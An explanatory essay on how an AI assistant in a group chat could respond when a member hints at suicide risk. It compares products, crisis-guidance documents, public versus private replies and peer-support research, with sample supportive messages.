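# How an AI in a group chat should respond when one member signals a crisis

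## What an AI in a group chat can see and do when someone is at risk

An AI assistant in a group chat reads some or all of the members' messages and can post replies that everyone in the chat sees. Sooner or later, someone in one of these chats will send a crisis signal, a message that suggests, openly or indirectly, that they may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or other serious danger. There are four main views on what the AI should do then: write to the person privately, answer in front of everyone, bring in a human who can help, or contact nobody unless the person agrees.

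In an invented case, nine friends share a group chat with an AI. Late one night one of them, Sam, writes that the others won't have to worry about him after this week. He doesn't mention suicide or ask for help, and nobody has asked the AI anything.

If Sam had typed the same words to an AI on his own, he would be the only user and the only reader of the reply, and the AI could go by what he said he wanted. In the group, eight other people may read his message, some within a minute and some at breakfast, and they will also read the AI's reply. If the AI was chatting about pizza earlier and now goes quiet, they will notice that too. It is unclear whom Sam is writing to. He may mean all eight, or just one friend he argued with that afternoon, and he has quite possibly forgotten the AI is there.

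The AI also has no single user whose wishes settle what happens next. Sam may want the subject dropped while one friend asks the AI what to do and another tells it to stay out of it. Some members may be under 18, and the AI may have no way to know. Sam also can't reliably take the message back, because anyone can screenshot it and some apps let a member export the whole conversation. GroupMe (2025), a messaging app owned by Microsoft, added AI summaries of missed messages in December 2025, so a friend could read a shortened version of Sam's message without scrolling up to the original.

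### What the products allow

How much of this an AI can notice depends on the product, and the products changed a good deal during 2026.

The closest match to Sam's chat was the group chat feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI began piloting the feature in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025, and started opening it to logged-in users worldwide a week later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), a user could invite up to twenty people by link, and anyone in the group could share the link. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply, so it could have answered Sam without anyone calling on it. It did not use memories from anyone's private chats or form new ones from the group chat.

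If someone under 18 used the chat, ChatGPT automatically reduced "exposure to sensitive content" for everyone in it, and parents could turn group chats off altogether. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether a frank reply to Sam would have counted as sensitive content. If so, a rule meant to protect a fifteen-year-old could also make the reply to someone in danger less frank. Each reply also used the models and usage allowance of the person ChatGPT was answering, so the quality of Sam's answer could have depended on Sam's subscription.

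OpenAI has since been retiring group chats in ChatGPT. Nobody has been able to start or join one since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats become read-only on a schedule that varies, and members keep the history. Microsoft also chose to retire group chats in its assistant, Copilot, which held up to 32 people according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, reported that the retirement would begin on August 18. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, however, tells users to save anything they want to keep, because the threads will not carry over.

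GroupMe still has an AI assistant that reads group chats, now called Mico. Microsoft introduced it as Coco in *Say Hi to Coco*. (The GroupMe assistant is separate from Copilot's animated character of the same name, which Microsoft removed from Copilot's voice mode in 2026, and it is not on the list of retired features.) According to Microsoft's *What is Mico on GroupMe?*, it sees every message after it joins, along with images, reactions and members' names, and it may receive a limited set of earlier messages. It speaks unprompted and has memory. A member who doesn't want Mico to read their messages has to leave the group or get Mico removed.

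Any member can tell Mico to talk less and it will adapt, so a friend who found it annoying may already have made it less likely to answer Sam. If Sam deletes his message, Mico may still retain it for some time, which Microsoft calls a known technical limitation. Microsoft's page has no rule for groups that include minors.

On WhatsApp, by contrast, the assistant, Meta AI, answers in a group when a member types its name. Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, reports from WhatsApp's help pages that Meta receives only the messages that mention the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it, and cannot read the rest of the group's messages. So Meta AI would not see Sam's message unless a friend shared it with the assistant. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025), a post on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deeplinks blog, points out that anything the friend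 typed to the assistant would lose the end-to-end encryption that otherwise lets only the people in a chat read it. Members can turn on a setting that blocks exports and some of the AI features, but they can still take screenshots. WhatsApp also offers AI summaries of unread messages, using a system that it says keeps the text from Meta. Its page on the assistant, like Microsoft's on Mico, has no rule about minors in a group.

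GroupMe's assistant, Copilot, is also of this second kind. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in GroupMe?* says that Copilot reads only what members send it, and that a group's owner can decide whether everyone, only admins or nobody may call it.

The newest products are mostly for work. Microsoft (2026) announced on December 4 that people can bring agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, into the chats, channels and meetings of Teams as "digital teammates". OpenAI had already introduced agents that a team can share in ChatGPT or Slack (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*). In September it added ChatGPT Space, which Holt's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (2026) describes as a place for projects and personal agents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), since August 25 a user on the Plus or Pro plan can have ChatGPT act whenever a chosen Slack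 channel receives a message. Somebody must first add ChatGPT to the channel, and any action that requires approval waits until the user reviews it. If Sam were a colleague writing at one in the morning, that action could be delayed until nine.

Some AIs are added to a group chat by an individual rather than a large company. P.W. (2026), in *An AI Bot for Your RCS Group Chat*, built one for an ordinary text-message group of friends. It answers when a message starts with "bot", and its replies begin with a robot emoji and come from P.W.'s own phone number. An AI can also read a group it doesn't belong to. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reported that a Mac user can give ChatGPT access to years of message threads without permission from anyone else in them. An AI with that access might find Sam's message while looking for a restaurant address, and it could tell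 only the user who asked for the address.

### The possible actions

An AI has five possible responses to Sam's message. It can stay silent, reply to all nine friends, or message one member, either Sam or a friend. It can alert a moderator, a person responsible for the safety and rules of an online community; in a friends' chat, the nearest equivalent is whoever created the group. Or it can alert someone outside the chat, such as a crisis service, the emergency services or a trusted contact (someone Sam has named in advance to be alerted if he seems to be at risk). The last two are forms of handoff, which means passing the person, or an alert about them, from the AI to a human who can help.

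The table sets these actions against what the companies have documented. "None described" means that the company's published description includes no such function.

| Product | Messages that reach the AI | Stay silent | Reply to all | Message one member | Alert a moderator | Alert someone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chats (winding down) | The group's conversation | Yes, by its own choice | Yes, until the chat is read-only | None described | None described | None described |
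| Mico in GroupMe | Everything after it joins, perhaps a little before | Yes, by its own choice | Yes, unprompted | A member can chat with it one to one; no sign that it can write first | None described | None described |
| Copilot in GroupMe | Only what members send it | Always, until called | Yes, when called | Only in a chat the member opens | None described | None described |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Only what members send it | Always, until called | Yes, when called | Only in a chat the member opens | None described | None described |
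| ChatGPT task watching a Slack channel | New messages in that channel | Yes | Depends on the task and its permissions | Depends on the task and its permissions | Depends on the task and its permissions | Depends on the task and its permissions |

The right-hand side of the table is nearly empty, and that is awkward for anyone who thinks the AI should write to Sam privately or fetch a human. Both are coherent proposals, but for a friends' chat they are mostly proposals for products that don't exist yet. Mico could get closest, by posting in the group that Sam is welcome to message it directly. Eight people would then know that the AI thought he might need to. (Whether the first reply belongs in public or in private is a dispute of its own.)

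Microsoft has people who review some Mico conversations for product improvement and "digital safety purposes". This review shouldn't count as a handoff, because Microsoft doesn't say how soon anyone will look or whether a reviewer would contact Sam or his friends.

A company could fill in the missing columns fairly easily. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that ChatGPT's personal agents, called Dots, can already text their own users first about things the users asked them to watch. OpenAI says this gives a Dot no access to the user's other text conversations, so it would not see Sam's message in an ordinary text group. With different permissions, though, an AI that can text someone about a price drop could also text someone about a friend, and a company would still have to decide whether it should.

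### How serious Sam's message is

Which action makes sense depends on how much danger Sam is in. *Responding to suicidal content online* provides a scale for judging this. The mental health charity Mind produced the guide for the National Suicide Prevention Alliance (NSPA), a coalition of organisations working to reduce suicide in England, and the NSPA published it in 2016. It is for moderators and others who run online communities for adults in England and Wales, whatever the community's topic.

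The guide is ten years old and partly out of date, since it refers readers to a 1998 data protection law that Parliament has replaced. The NSPA still offers it, and IFTAS, which supports moderators, recommends it. The guide draws on consultation with specialists and with people who had sought or given support online for suicidal feelings. Its levels therefore reflect experienced opinion and are not a tested way to predict who will act.

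The guide has three levels of need. At medium need, someone has suicidal thoughts or feelings but is not at immediate risk of taking their life. That person needs a safe space to talk, empathy and information about where to get more help. At high need, the person is at risk of harming themselves, has clear intent, or has a plan with a method or a timeline. The NSPA recommends one-to-one crisis support from a trained professional at this level. At immediate need, the person has taken action to end their life and needs urgent medical attention.

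Sam's message is close to two that the NSPA's guide gives as examples of how people talk about suicide indirectly: "Soon you won't have to worry about me" and "I'll not be around next week." The guide also lists being a burden to others as a theme moderators should watch for. It doesn't assign a level to either example.

Only the phrase "after this week" suggests that Sam's need is high. If it refers to suicide, he has a timeline, which is enough for a high rating. But he has stated no plan or intent, and the phrase could have an ordinary meaning. His friends may have been fussing over him during his exams, which end on Friday, or he may be about to pay back the money he owes them. He could also feel hopeless and like a burden without having planned anything, which would make his need medium.

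Sam could also be at the top of the scale, immediate need. The guide's definition of that level requires that the person has already acted, but one of its examples is someone who says goodbye to everyone and says they won't be there tomorrow, with no mention of having done anything. The guide's emergency instructions also cover anyone with a clear and immediate plan. So the guide doesn't clearly separate high from immediate need for messages like Sam's. A more useful term here is imminent risk, meaning danger so close that the person may act very soon or has already begun to. Sam's message doesn't show whether he is at imminent risk.

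High is probably the right provisional level. The NSPA advises moderators who are unsure to err on the side of caution and take the post seriously, and it warns that the way people write about their feelings doesn't always match how distressed they are. The AI could therefore infer very little about Sam's distress from a joking tone. It can take the message seriously while still thinking that it may well be about exams.

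To narrow things down, the guide tells moderators to check the context: what the person has posted recently, what happened before and after the message, and any earlier dealings with them. If they can, they should start a conversation and ask short, direct questions, including whether the person is talking about suicide and whether they are alone. An AI's access to that context varies with the product. Mico might have weeks of the group's messages to go on. Meta AI would have whatever a worried friend pasted in. ChatGPT in a group chat had the group's conversation but none of its memory from private ones, so if Sam had spent the previous evening telling it how bad things were, that knowledge would have stayed out of the group. The rule protected his privacy and removed what may have been the best evidence about what he meant. (How well models recognise danger even with the full conversation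 in front of them is a separate matter.)

Sam's friends probably know more about him than any of these systems do. One of his friends can likely say whether he has an exam on Friday and whether he has talked like this before. But an AI that can post only to the whole group has to ask them in front of Sam.

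## The case for a short public reply and a private conversation

One way around that problem is to split the response in two. The AI posts a single supportive message in the group chat, with information on where to get help, and doesn't open a conversation there. If Sam wants to say more, he can do it somewhere the other eight members can't read it.

The best argument for moving the conversation to a private chat is that Sam will probably be more honest there. If someone asks him in front of eight friends whether he is thinking about suicide, he may well make a joke of it even if the answer is yes. *Tips for talking to someone online* (2023), from the Australian suicide prevention charity R U OK?, recommends giving support in private so that the person feels safe opening up. A private conversation also protects Sam's dignity. Otherwise, even if he feels much better in a fortnight, he will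 still be in a group with eight people who read everything he said that night.

Privacy also protects the friends. An honest answer to a question about plans can contain details that are dangerous for a reader who is struggling, and the AI may not know which of the eight friends is struggling. The review *Suicide Prevention in Youth* warns that descriptions of methods could contribute to contagion among some young people, in which exposure to suicide makes suicidal behaviour more likely in others. Helping can also be hard on the helper. In *The Mental Health and Social Media Use of Young Australians*, a quarter of those who had supported a suicidal person on social media said they felt worse afterwards, compared with 5% of those who had sought help there for themselves.

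### The NSPA on private and public replies

The National Suicide Prevention Alliance (NSPA) compares the two kinds of reply in its guide for moderators. In private, a moderator can discuss things that would be unsafe for others to read, but the community can't see that anyone has responded. A public reply shows members that someone is dealing with the situation and gives them a good response to copy. It may also reach other people in distress who haven't posted. But the NSPA wants the public reply to be a one-off and any conversation to always be in private, because it may become unsafe for others.

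These two preferences are compatible because the risk comes from the back-and-forth. Nobody knows what the next message in an exchange will contain, but a moderator controls every word of a one-off reply.

The guide's flow chart turns this into a series of decisions:

1. Is the post safe for other people to read? If not, remove the unsafe content.
2. Does the moderator need to reply? If members are already giving good support, it may be enough to keep an eye on the post and the person.
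3. Can the moderator contact the person privately? If not, send a public one-off reply and keep watching in case things get worse.
4. Can the moderator hold a safe and supportive one-to-one conversation? If not, send a private one-off message and keep watching.
5. Can the moderator provide therapeutic support, which requires professional training? If not, start an ordinary private conversation, find out more and reassess.

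If the person ever seems to have a plan to take their life, or has already acted, the moderator stops using the chart and follows the emergency instructions.

A moderator who can write privately ends up doing so on every branch, so the public reply is only a fallback. But elsewhere in the guide, the NSPA advises responding publicly so the community knows someone is handling the situation. If the reply has to be private, the NSPA suggests looking for a way to tell the community while respecting the person's privacy. A short public reply followed by a private message is a reasonable way to follow all of this advice, but the guide never sets out the two steps as a single procedure.

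Step 4 is difficult for an AI. The NSPA wants moderators to consider, before they start a conversation, how much time they have, whether they could do the same again in future, and whether they can follow through if the person needs help. An AI has the time and can do the same again, since it is available late at night and will be there tomorrow. But it would struggle to follow through, because the assistants in friends' chats have no documented way to alert anyone outside the chat. By these criteria, most of them should probably send Sam one private message, if they can, and leave the longer conversation to somebody else.

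### How #chatsafe softened its rule

The other main guide is #chatsafe, from Orygen, an Australian centre for youth mental health. It is for young people who talk about suicide online, so it is closer to Sam's friends than a manual for moderators. In the first edition, Robinson, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *#chatsafe*, were as firm as the NSPA: "Always respond in private", because the conversation may upset others. Orygen's *#chatsafe Top 10 tips* also advises anyone who feels comfortable responding to contact the person privately. (The tip sheet still lists an old number for the American suicide lifeline, so it probably follows the first edition.)

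The advice comes from a Delphi study, a method for finding out what experts agree on when there is little direct evidence. Panel members rate a list of statements, see how the group rated them, and then rate the disputed ones again. Robinson, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *The #chatsafe project*, drew 284 statements from 73 articles, websites and other sources. Two panels rated them, one of 43 professionals (suicide researchers and media specialists) and one of 27 young people aged 18 to 25. The guide included only the statements that at least 80% of each panel called essential or important, just over 170 in total.

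One failed statement was that anyone worried about a post should always contact its writer directly. The young people wanted this in the guide, and one commented that "of course" they would reach out. The professionals didn't endorse it because they were concerned that responding to someone at risk is complicated and that young people might take on too much responsibility. An AI can't be overburdened in the way a seventeen-year-old can, so the concern about responsibility mostly doesn't apply when an AI replies.

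For the second edition, described in *#chatsafe 2.0*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues recruited 29 professionals and 74 young people, most of whom had experience of self-harm or suicide. Statements again needed endorsement from 80% of both panels, and 191 of 454 passed. The questionnaire included every statement from the first edition, so the new panels presumably could have kept the rule about always responding in private, but it isn't in the new guide. In *#chatsafe*, Thorn, McKay and colleagues (2023) instead tell readers to choose a medium that they are comfortable with and that best suits the relationship and the situation, such as a public comment, private message, call or visit. They add that the reader could ask the person which they would prefer.

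The newer advice suits Sam's chat better. A blanket rule makes sense for a forum of strangers, where a moderator can't know who is reading. Among nine friends, one may do best to phone Sam and another to turn up at his door. The AI has fewer options and a less obvious relationship with Sam, but it can at least let him choose the medium.

Agreement among experts is useful where nobody has run a trial, and both #chatsafe panels included people who would use the advice. But 80% agreement that something belongs in a guide doesn't show that it works. La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) report in *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* that two before-and-after evaluations of #chatsafe's social media content had good results, and that the results of a randomised trial are still being prepared for publication. Those studies are about a campaign to teach young people the guidelines. They don't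 compare people who got a private reply with people who got a public one, and none of the replies come from an AI.

### Wording the first reply

The guides agree much more closely about what to say. The NSPA recommends short, simple sentences that show the writer has listened. Online, that means using the person's own words and reflecting back what they seem to be saying. The reply should validate the feeling without asking for reasons or offering solutions. It should also state honestly what the writer can and can't do, and suggest places to get help. Thorn and colleagues add that it helps to say exactly which part of the person's message caused the worry.

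The list of things to avoid includes some that come naturally, such as "Chin up", "I'm sure you'll feel better tomorrow" and "you have so much to live for", which all imply that the person has misjudged their own life. The NSPA also warns against asking about the person's children, family or partner. The equivalent in a group chat would be asking Sam to think of his friends while they are all watching. Thorn and colleagues advise against comparing the person's distress with something worse, accusing them of attention-seeking, or joking, although they allow that humour may help in a one-to-one conversation between people who are close. An AI that has been joking with the group should probably stop when a member signals a crisis.

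Following this advice, the public half of the AI's reply to Sam might be:

> Sam, you said the others won't have to worry about you after this week, and I'm taking that seriously. If you're having thoughts of suicide, you can call or text the crisis line now, and if you might act on them, I'm asking you to call emergency services. You can also talk to someone here you trust, and anyone in this chat can message me separately.

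The real message would include the local numbers. It uses "I'm taking that seriously" rather than "I'm worried about you", the opening of R U OK?'s sample, because worry is a strange thing for an AI to claim. It mentions suicide, as the NSPA's sample public reply does, since a vaguer message might leave Sam unsure whether anyone had understood. It contains no question. If the AI asked Sam in the group whether he was suicidal, he would have to answer there or visibly not answer, and the one-off reply would become a public conversation. The AI should ask him in private. The first #chatsafe guide, by Robinson and colleagues, suggests saying what the person posted, saying that it sounds as though they might be feeling suicidal, and asking whether that is the case.

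If Sam only meant his exams, he can say so, and the cost is some embarrassment and a few jokes about the AI.

In *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*, a study of private messages on the Chinese platform Weibo, people mostly preferred short texts and were more likely to open a link if the account that sent it seemed reliable. The NSPA warns that templates, used badly, can make someone in crisis feel rejected or ignored, especially if they have seen the same one before. An AI whose maker has given it one approved paragraph for every crisis signal runs this risk.

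### Taking a message down

The first step in the NSPA's chart was to remove unsafe content, which included methods, graphic descriptions, plans that mention a time, goodbyes, and posts that make other people feel responsible for the writer's safety. Sam's message mentions an approximate time and could be a goodbye, so a strict moderator might delete it.

Removing the message would usually be a mistake in a friends' chat. The eight friends are the people most able to help, and those who hadn't yet read it wouldn't know to call him. The case for removal is much stronger if a message describes a method. Even then, the NSPA lets the moderator edit a post to make it safe, so the part that tells his friends he is in trouble could stay.

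When a message has to be removed, whoever removes it should tell the person why. The NSPA's procedure is to contact them, explain what was unsafe, tell them where to get help and encourage them to post again in safer words. Its sample message first tells the person that the moderators have seen the post and are worried about them, and only then mentions the rule. The NSPA cautions moderators not to make the person feel that they have done something wrong or upset anyone. Someone in distress may be unable to take in the rules and may reply angrily.

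An AI should therefore give the explanation privately where possible, and should never show the group a bare notice that Sam broke a safety policy. Removing Sam from the chat would be worse. The NSPA points out that suspending an account may take away a valuable source of support. Thorn and colleagues tell moderators who do suspend or remove a member to explain the decision to that person, perhaps with links to helplines.

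### Where the plan breaks down

Splitting the reply assumes that the AI can talk to Sam privately, but most group assistants can only invite him to message them. The sample reply addresses the invitation to everyone, which singles Sam out less and includes anyone else who is struggling but hasn't said so. Sam may still not accept. If he does, he might have to explain everything again, because the private chat may not include what he wrote in the group.

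A person can do the private half instead. Sam's friends presumably have his number. R U OK? suggests that someone who doesn't know the person well enough should contact somebody in their network, say that they are worried, and ask how to get the person help. An AI that can post only to the group could follow a version of this by suggesting that whoever is closest to Sam call him. (How much it should ask of the other members is the main question for those who want the AI to answer in the open.)

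If the AI can start a private conversation with Sam and does only that, the group sees no response. Eight people may conclude that the AI missed the message or didn't think it was serious, and some of them may take it less seriously as a result. The public reply is largely meant to prevent this. A friend may still ask the AI later whether Sam has answered. The AI then has to keep Sam's confidence without sounding evasive, which is hard because even "I can't discuss that" suggests that there is something to discuss.

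### Sophie Rottenberg

The most serious worry about the private conversation is that it may take the place of talking to a person. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story reported by NPR, is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Over several months she had confided in ChatGPT, using a prompt shared on Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know she was suicidal. They found out months after her death, when the friend asked to see her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

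Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot there would have been more "spillover" into her daughter's relationships with real people, and that her daughter might be alive. Nobody can know this. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Rottenberg might have told no one even without the chatbot. Reiley describes her as deeply ashamed of falling apart after a successful life, and according to WKBW, Rottenberg's prompt told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or outside resources. Still, it is plausible, as Reiley suggests, that any relief from confiding in an AI reduces the pressure to confide in anyone else.

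ChatGPT still suggested a therapist, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line despite the prompt, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it was bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thinks the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and helped her find a way to do so.

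Someone who favours the private conversation could fairly reply that Rottenberg's conversations were secret from the start, whereas Sam has already told eight people that something may be wrong. A public reply makes his message harder for any of them to overlook. That is a good reason for the AI to reply publicly as well, even when it can reach Sam privately and he would prefer that.

Whiteside's criticism also suggests using the private conversation to help Sam talk to someone in the group. The AI could ask him which of the eight he would find it easiest to talk to, what is stopping him, and whether he would like help with the first line of a text. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT now encourages people at risk to contact someone they trust. For users who have named a trusted contact, it also suggests ways to start that conversation. MPR News doesn't report how often people use the feature or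 whether they go on to have the conversation.

The guides recommend a private conversation with a human being. The NSPA wrote for moderators, and R U OK? wrote for friends. Thorn and colleagues advise a person in crisis to message a friend or relative they trust instead of posting publicly. This advice better supports having the AI write the short public reply and one of the friends call Sam. It does not support moving him from a chat with eight friends to one with only an AI. If the friends are all asleep, the AI may be the only one available to talk, and it should then use the conversation to get Sam to a crisis line or to wake one of them up.

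## The case for answering in the open and helping the other members help

If one of Sam's friends is awake, she can call him, hear how he sounds and be at his door in twenty minutes, none of which the AI can do. Most people who want the AI to answer in the open start from this difference. They see the other members as the best helpers present, so they want the AI's reply to prompt them to act and then leave them room to help.

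Sam also chose to write to a chat with eight friends in it, when he could have written to a crisis line or to an AI on his own. *What Can I Do as Somebody Who Only Knows Her* (Brien, Cliffe and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people with suicidal thoughts may be more likely to tell a friend or relative than a professional. It also reports that two out of three people who died by suicide in 2023 had had no contact with mental health services. Annie Fardell Hartley, an Australian researcher, told AAP that young people who post veiled messages want others to see and validate them, and that this helps to calm the crisis. She interviewed only five young adults, along with their family and friends. But if she is right about someone like Sam, an AI that hurries him into a private chat takes him away from the audience he wanted.

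The friends don't need to be eloquent. Owens and colleagues, as summarised by Brien and colleagues, interviewed people who had prevented a stranger's suicide and people whose own suicide a stranger had prevented. Whether the person felt validated, connected and safe mattered much more than what anybody said. In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman compared similar users of Reddit's mental health communities who had received different kinds of comments. Comments conveying that a person was valued or belonged played a larger part in reducing later suicidal ideation than other kinds of support. An AI can write "you're one of us", but the message is more convincing from one of the nine.

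### How peer communities share the work

Members write most of the replies on peer support sites, partly because the sites have so few moderators. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, had more than 516,000 members and eight active moderators in February 2025. The moderators enforce rules against tough love, guilt-tripping, trolling and promoting suicide, and the forum advises members not to recommend particular therapies or medication.

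Other sites let members handle less. TalkLife, a large peer support platform, relies on mostly untrained members but has systems to hide triggering content. 7 Cups trains its volunteer "listeners" and asks new users to confirm that they are not in crisis. According to *Systemic therapy informed self-help and paraprofessional training in a naturalistic setting*, it directs anyone in crisis to other services. So Sam's message might get him a reply from a stranger on r/SuicideWatch and a list of helplines on 7 Cups.

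The NSPA says every post about suicide should get a response, though not necessarily from a moderator. The moderator must step in if the content is unsafe, the person isn't getting appropriate support, or they need urgent help. In one of the guide's two examples, someone who has lost faith in their care team gets practical suggestions from other members and says they feel a bit better, so the moderator can leave the thread alone. In the other, someone frightened by their own suicidal thoughts gets sympathy and hugs, but the moderator should still reply, presumably because nobody has mentioned where to get help.

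A row of hearts under Sam's message would therefore not be enough. If a friend writes "I'm calling you now, pick up", the AI could then go quiet, but it should first add the crisis line's number in a sentence, because Sam may badly need help and his friend may not get through.

The best evidence on supervised group chats comes from comparing two mental health apps. The first, which has since closed, hosted unmoderated chats. Its developers later launched a near-identical app with a moderator in every room, using psychology students with some training in peer support. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) compared 7,079 conversations from the first app with 317 from the second. Toxic messages fell from 5.2% to 1.0% when a moderator was present, and the median user wrote ten messages per conversation instead of about five. How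 much the moderator said made little difference, except to how well people stayed on topic, which is encouraging for an AI that mostly keeps quiet.

However, only 40% of the moderated conversations had more than two participants, compared with about 70% of the unmoderated ones. Wadden and colleagues suggest that members may have lost interest in supporting each other once a moderator was there. The difference may also just reflect that a moderator was always available for a one-to-one chat, and the members who did talk to each other showed more signs of trust. Still, an AI that answers Sam at length could make his friends less likely to support him, because they may feel that someone is already dealing with it.

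### What to tell a friend who asks

Suppose one of the friends, Jo, asks the AI what to do about Sam. If she asked a crisis line that question, she would be a third-party contact, a person who asks for help because they are worried about someone else. The supplement to the American 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* covers how to respond to these contacts.

If Jo reported that Sam was at imminent risk, the counsellor would ask what she knew about his state of mind, how to reach each of them and how they knew each other. The guidance supports keeping her anonymous only if naming her could put her or Sam in more danger, or if her identity hardly matters, as with a passer-by.

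The counsellor might then set up a three-way call with Jo and Sam. If Sam has a therapist whom he won't or can't tell, Jo could join a call with the therapist instead. The counsellor might also check whether Jo is willing and able to do some practical things:

- move anything Sam could use to hurt himself out of reach
- stay with him for a manageable time until a professional can see him
- take him to a professional or a hospital
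- work with a mobile crisis team that comes to assess him

If Jo can't help, the counsellor can use her information to contact Sam directly or to find somebody else who can. (The line may also send emergency services without his agreement as a last resort, which Jo should know before she rings.)

An AI can do almost nothing on that list, so it should spend its reply on helping Jo do it. If she asked in a separate chat, it might write:

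> Call Sam now. You don't need perfect words. Ask whether he's having thoughts of suicide and whether he's done anything to hurt himself today. If he's having those thoughts, stay on the phone or go to him, and ring the crisis line together. If he's hurt himself or might be about to, call emergency services. If you can't reach him, ring the crisis line yourself, with his number and address ready. They'll probably want your name too. If this is too much for you tonight, tell me and we'll work out who else can do it.

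The two questions are close to the ones 988 requires its counsellors to ask everybody. The NSPA says that talking about suicide safely and supportively reduces the risk. Jo may worry that asking about it will put the idea in Sam's head, which the NSPA lists as a myth.

If Jo asks in the group, Sam will read the answer, so the AI should write something that won't make him feel his friends are managing him, such as "Jo, could you ring Sam now? He might like to hear from you." It can give her the rest of its advice if she opens a private chat.

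### How well peers reply

Most people who answer suicidal posts try to help. Phillips, Thakral and Mann's *Factors Associated with Assistance and Baiting in Response to Threat of Suicide* examined 175 posts that their writers had marked as suicidal on r/sad, another Reddit forum. Commenters offered help on 158 of them (90.3%) and suggested mental health services on 72. On eight (4.6%), someone encouraged the poster to take their life. Posts with more comments were more likely to attract both help and encouragement of suicide. The researchers couldn't see deleted posts, so they may have missed some of the worst replies.

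Silence is a more common failure on r/SuicideWatch, where Shimgekar and colleagues found that 19.5% of 59,607 posts had no comments. The median comment was eleven words long. They also had GPT-4o, now an old model, write replies to the posts. Its replies matched the posts more closely in meaning than members' replies did, but they were less varied, and the expert reviewers often found that they had too little personal context and emotional depth.

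Help from strangers also tends to stay online. In *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, 13 participants said they had announced a planned suicide on Instagram. Most described people offering help or trying to talk them out of it, but only four knew of anyone doing something offline, such as calling the police or telling the participant's parents. Sam's friends are much better placed to help offline.

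It is harder to show that peer support reduces suicidal thoughts. *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention* describes a survey in which 31% of forum users said taking part had made their suicidal thoughts less intense. These were self-reports, and the forums did not increase help-seeking elsewhere. The review *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People* found improvements in several symptoms, including suicidal ideation, particularly where professionals were involved and moderation was rigorous. This supports having someone oversee the helpers, but it doesn't show that an AI could do so.

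The evidence of hostility comes mostly from anonymous forums and probably overstates the danger among nine friends. Friends are more likely to be clumsy than hostile, and may joke, argue, or give medical advice. *Not letting them set the music* describes such replies in one Reddit community, including a promise that antidepressants "take those thoughts away".

### Coaching the helpers

An AI might be able to help friends reply less clumsily. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this idea with 300 TalkLife supporters. Everyone had a short lesson on empathy and then wrote replies to ten real posts. While writing, 139 could ask an AI called HAILEY for suggestions, and the other 161 worked alone. HAILEY suggested sentences to add or use as replacements, such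 as "It must be a real struggle!" instead of "Don't worry!"

Other TalkLife users compared the replies and found the AI-assisted ones more empathic 46.87% of the time and the unassisted ones 37.40% of the time, with the rest tied. On an automatic empathy scale from 0 to 6, the assisted replies averaged 1.77, which was 19.6% higher than the unassisted average of 1.48. Among supporters who said they found replying difficult, the increase was 38.88%, although the researchers ran that comparison after the fact.

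These are useful gains from a low base. The original TalkLife replies to the same posts averaged only 1.11, and the unassisted group's improvement over them was larger than the gain HAILEY added. The empathy lesson may explain part of that improvement, and keener supporters may have volunteered for the trial.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about Sam. Sharma and colleagues removed posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and recommended passing those to therapists. For safety, they ran the study outside TalkLife. They measured the empathy in the replies, so they don't know whether the replies would have made anyone in distress feel better.

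Later work has mostly extended the idea without closing this gap. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), some peer supporters used AI suggestions when they weren't sure how to continue, and one wanted the tool to add links to resources when the risk was higher. Peer supporters and experts didn't always agree about what good support looked like, which complicates training a coach on peers' preferences. *LLUMI* (2026) does roughly that, using upvotes and downvotes from online communities to improve smaller models. But an upvote only shows that a reader liked a reply, and the person in distress may have felt differently.

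In the largest follow-up, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting an AI that played someone with a problem such as a lost job or a death in the family. None of the scenarios involved suicide. With an AI coach, 21.6% of participants reliably improved, compared with 2.9% of those who got no feedback. Two videos totalling about a minute and a half helped only 9.0% overall, but they reduced unsolicited advice about as much as the coach did.

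Jo might use one line of coaching at one in the morning, such as "let him talk before you suggest anything", though she won't take a course. She should probably write the message herself. Sam knows how she texts and might notice if an AI wrote it, and Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard once they learn that an empathic message came from an AI.

### When everyone waits for someone else

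The main practical objection to relying on the friends is that each of the eight may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the bystander intervention model, which Brien and colleagues use, a witness has to notice the situation, see it as an emergency, take responsibility, decide what to do and then do it, and can fail at any of these steps.

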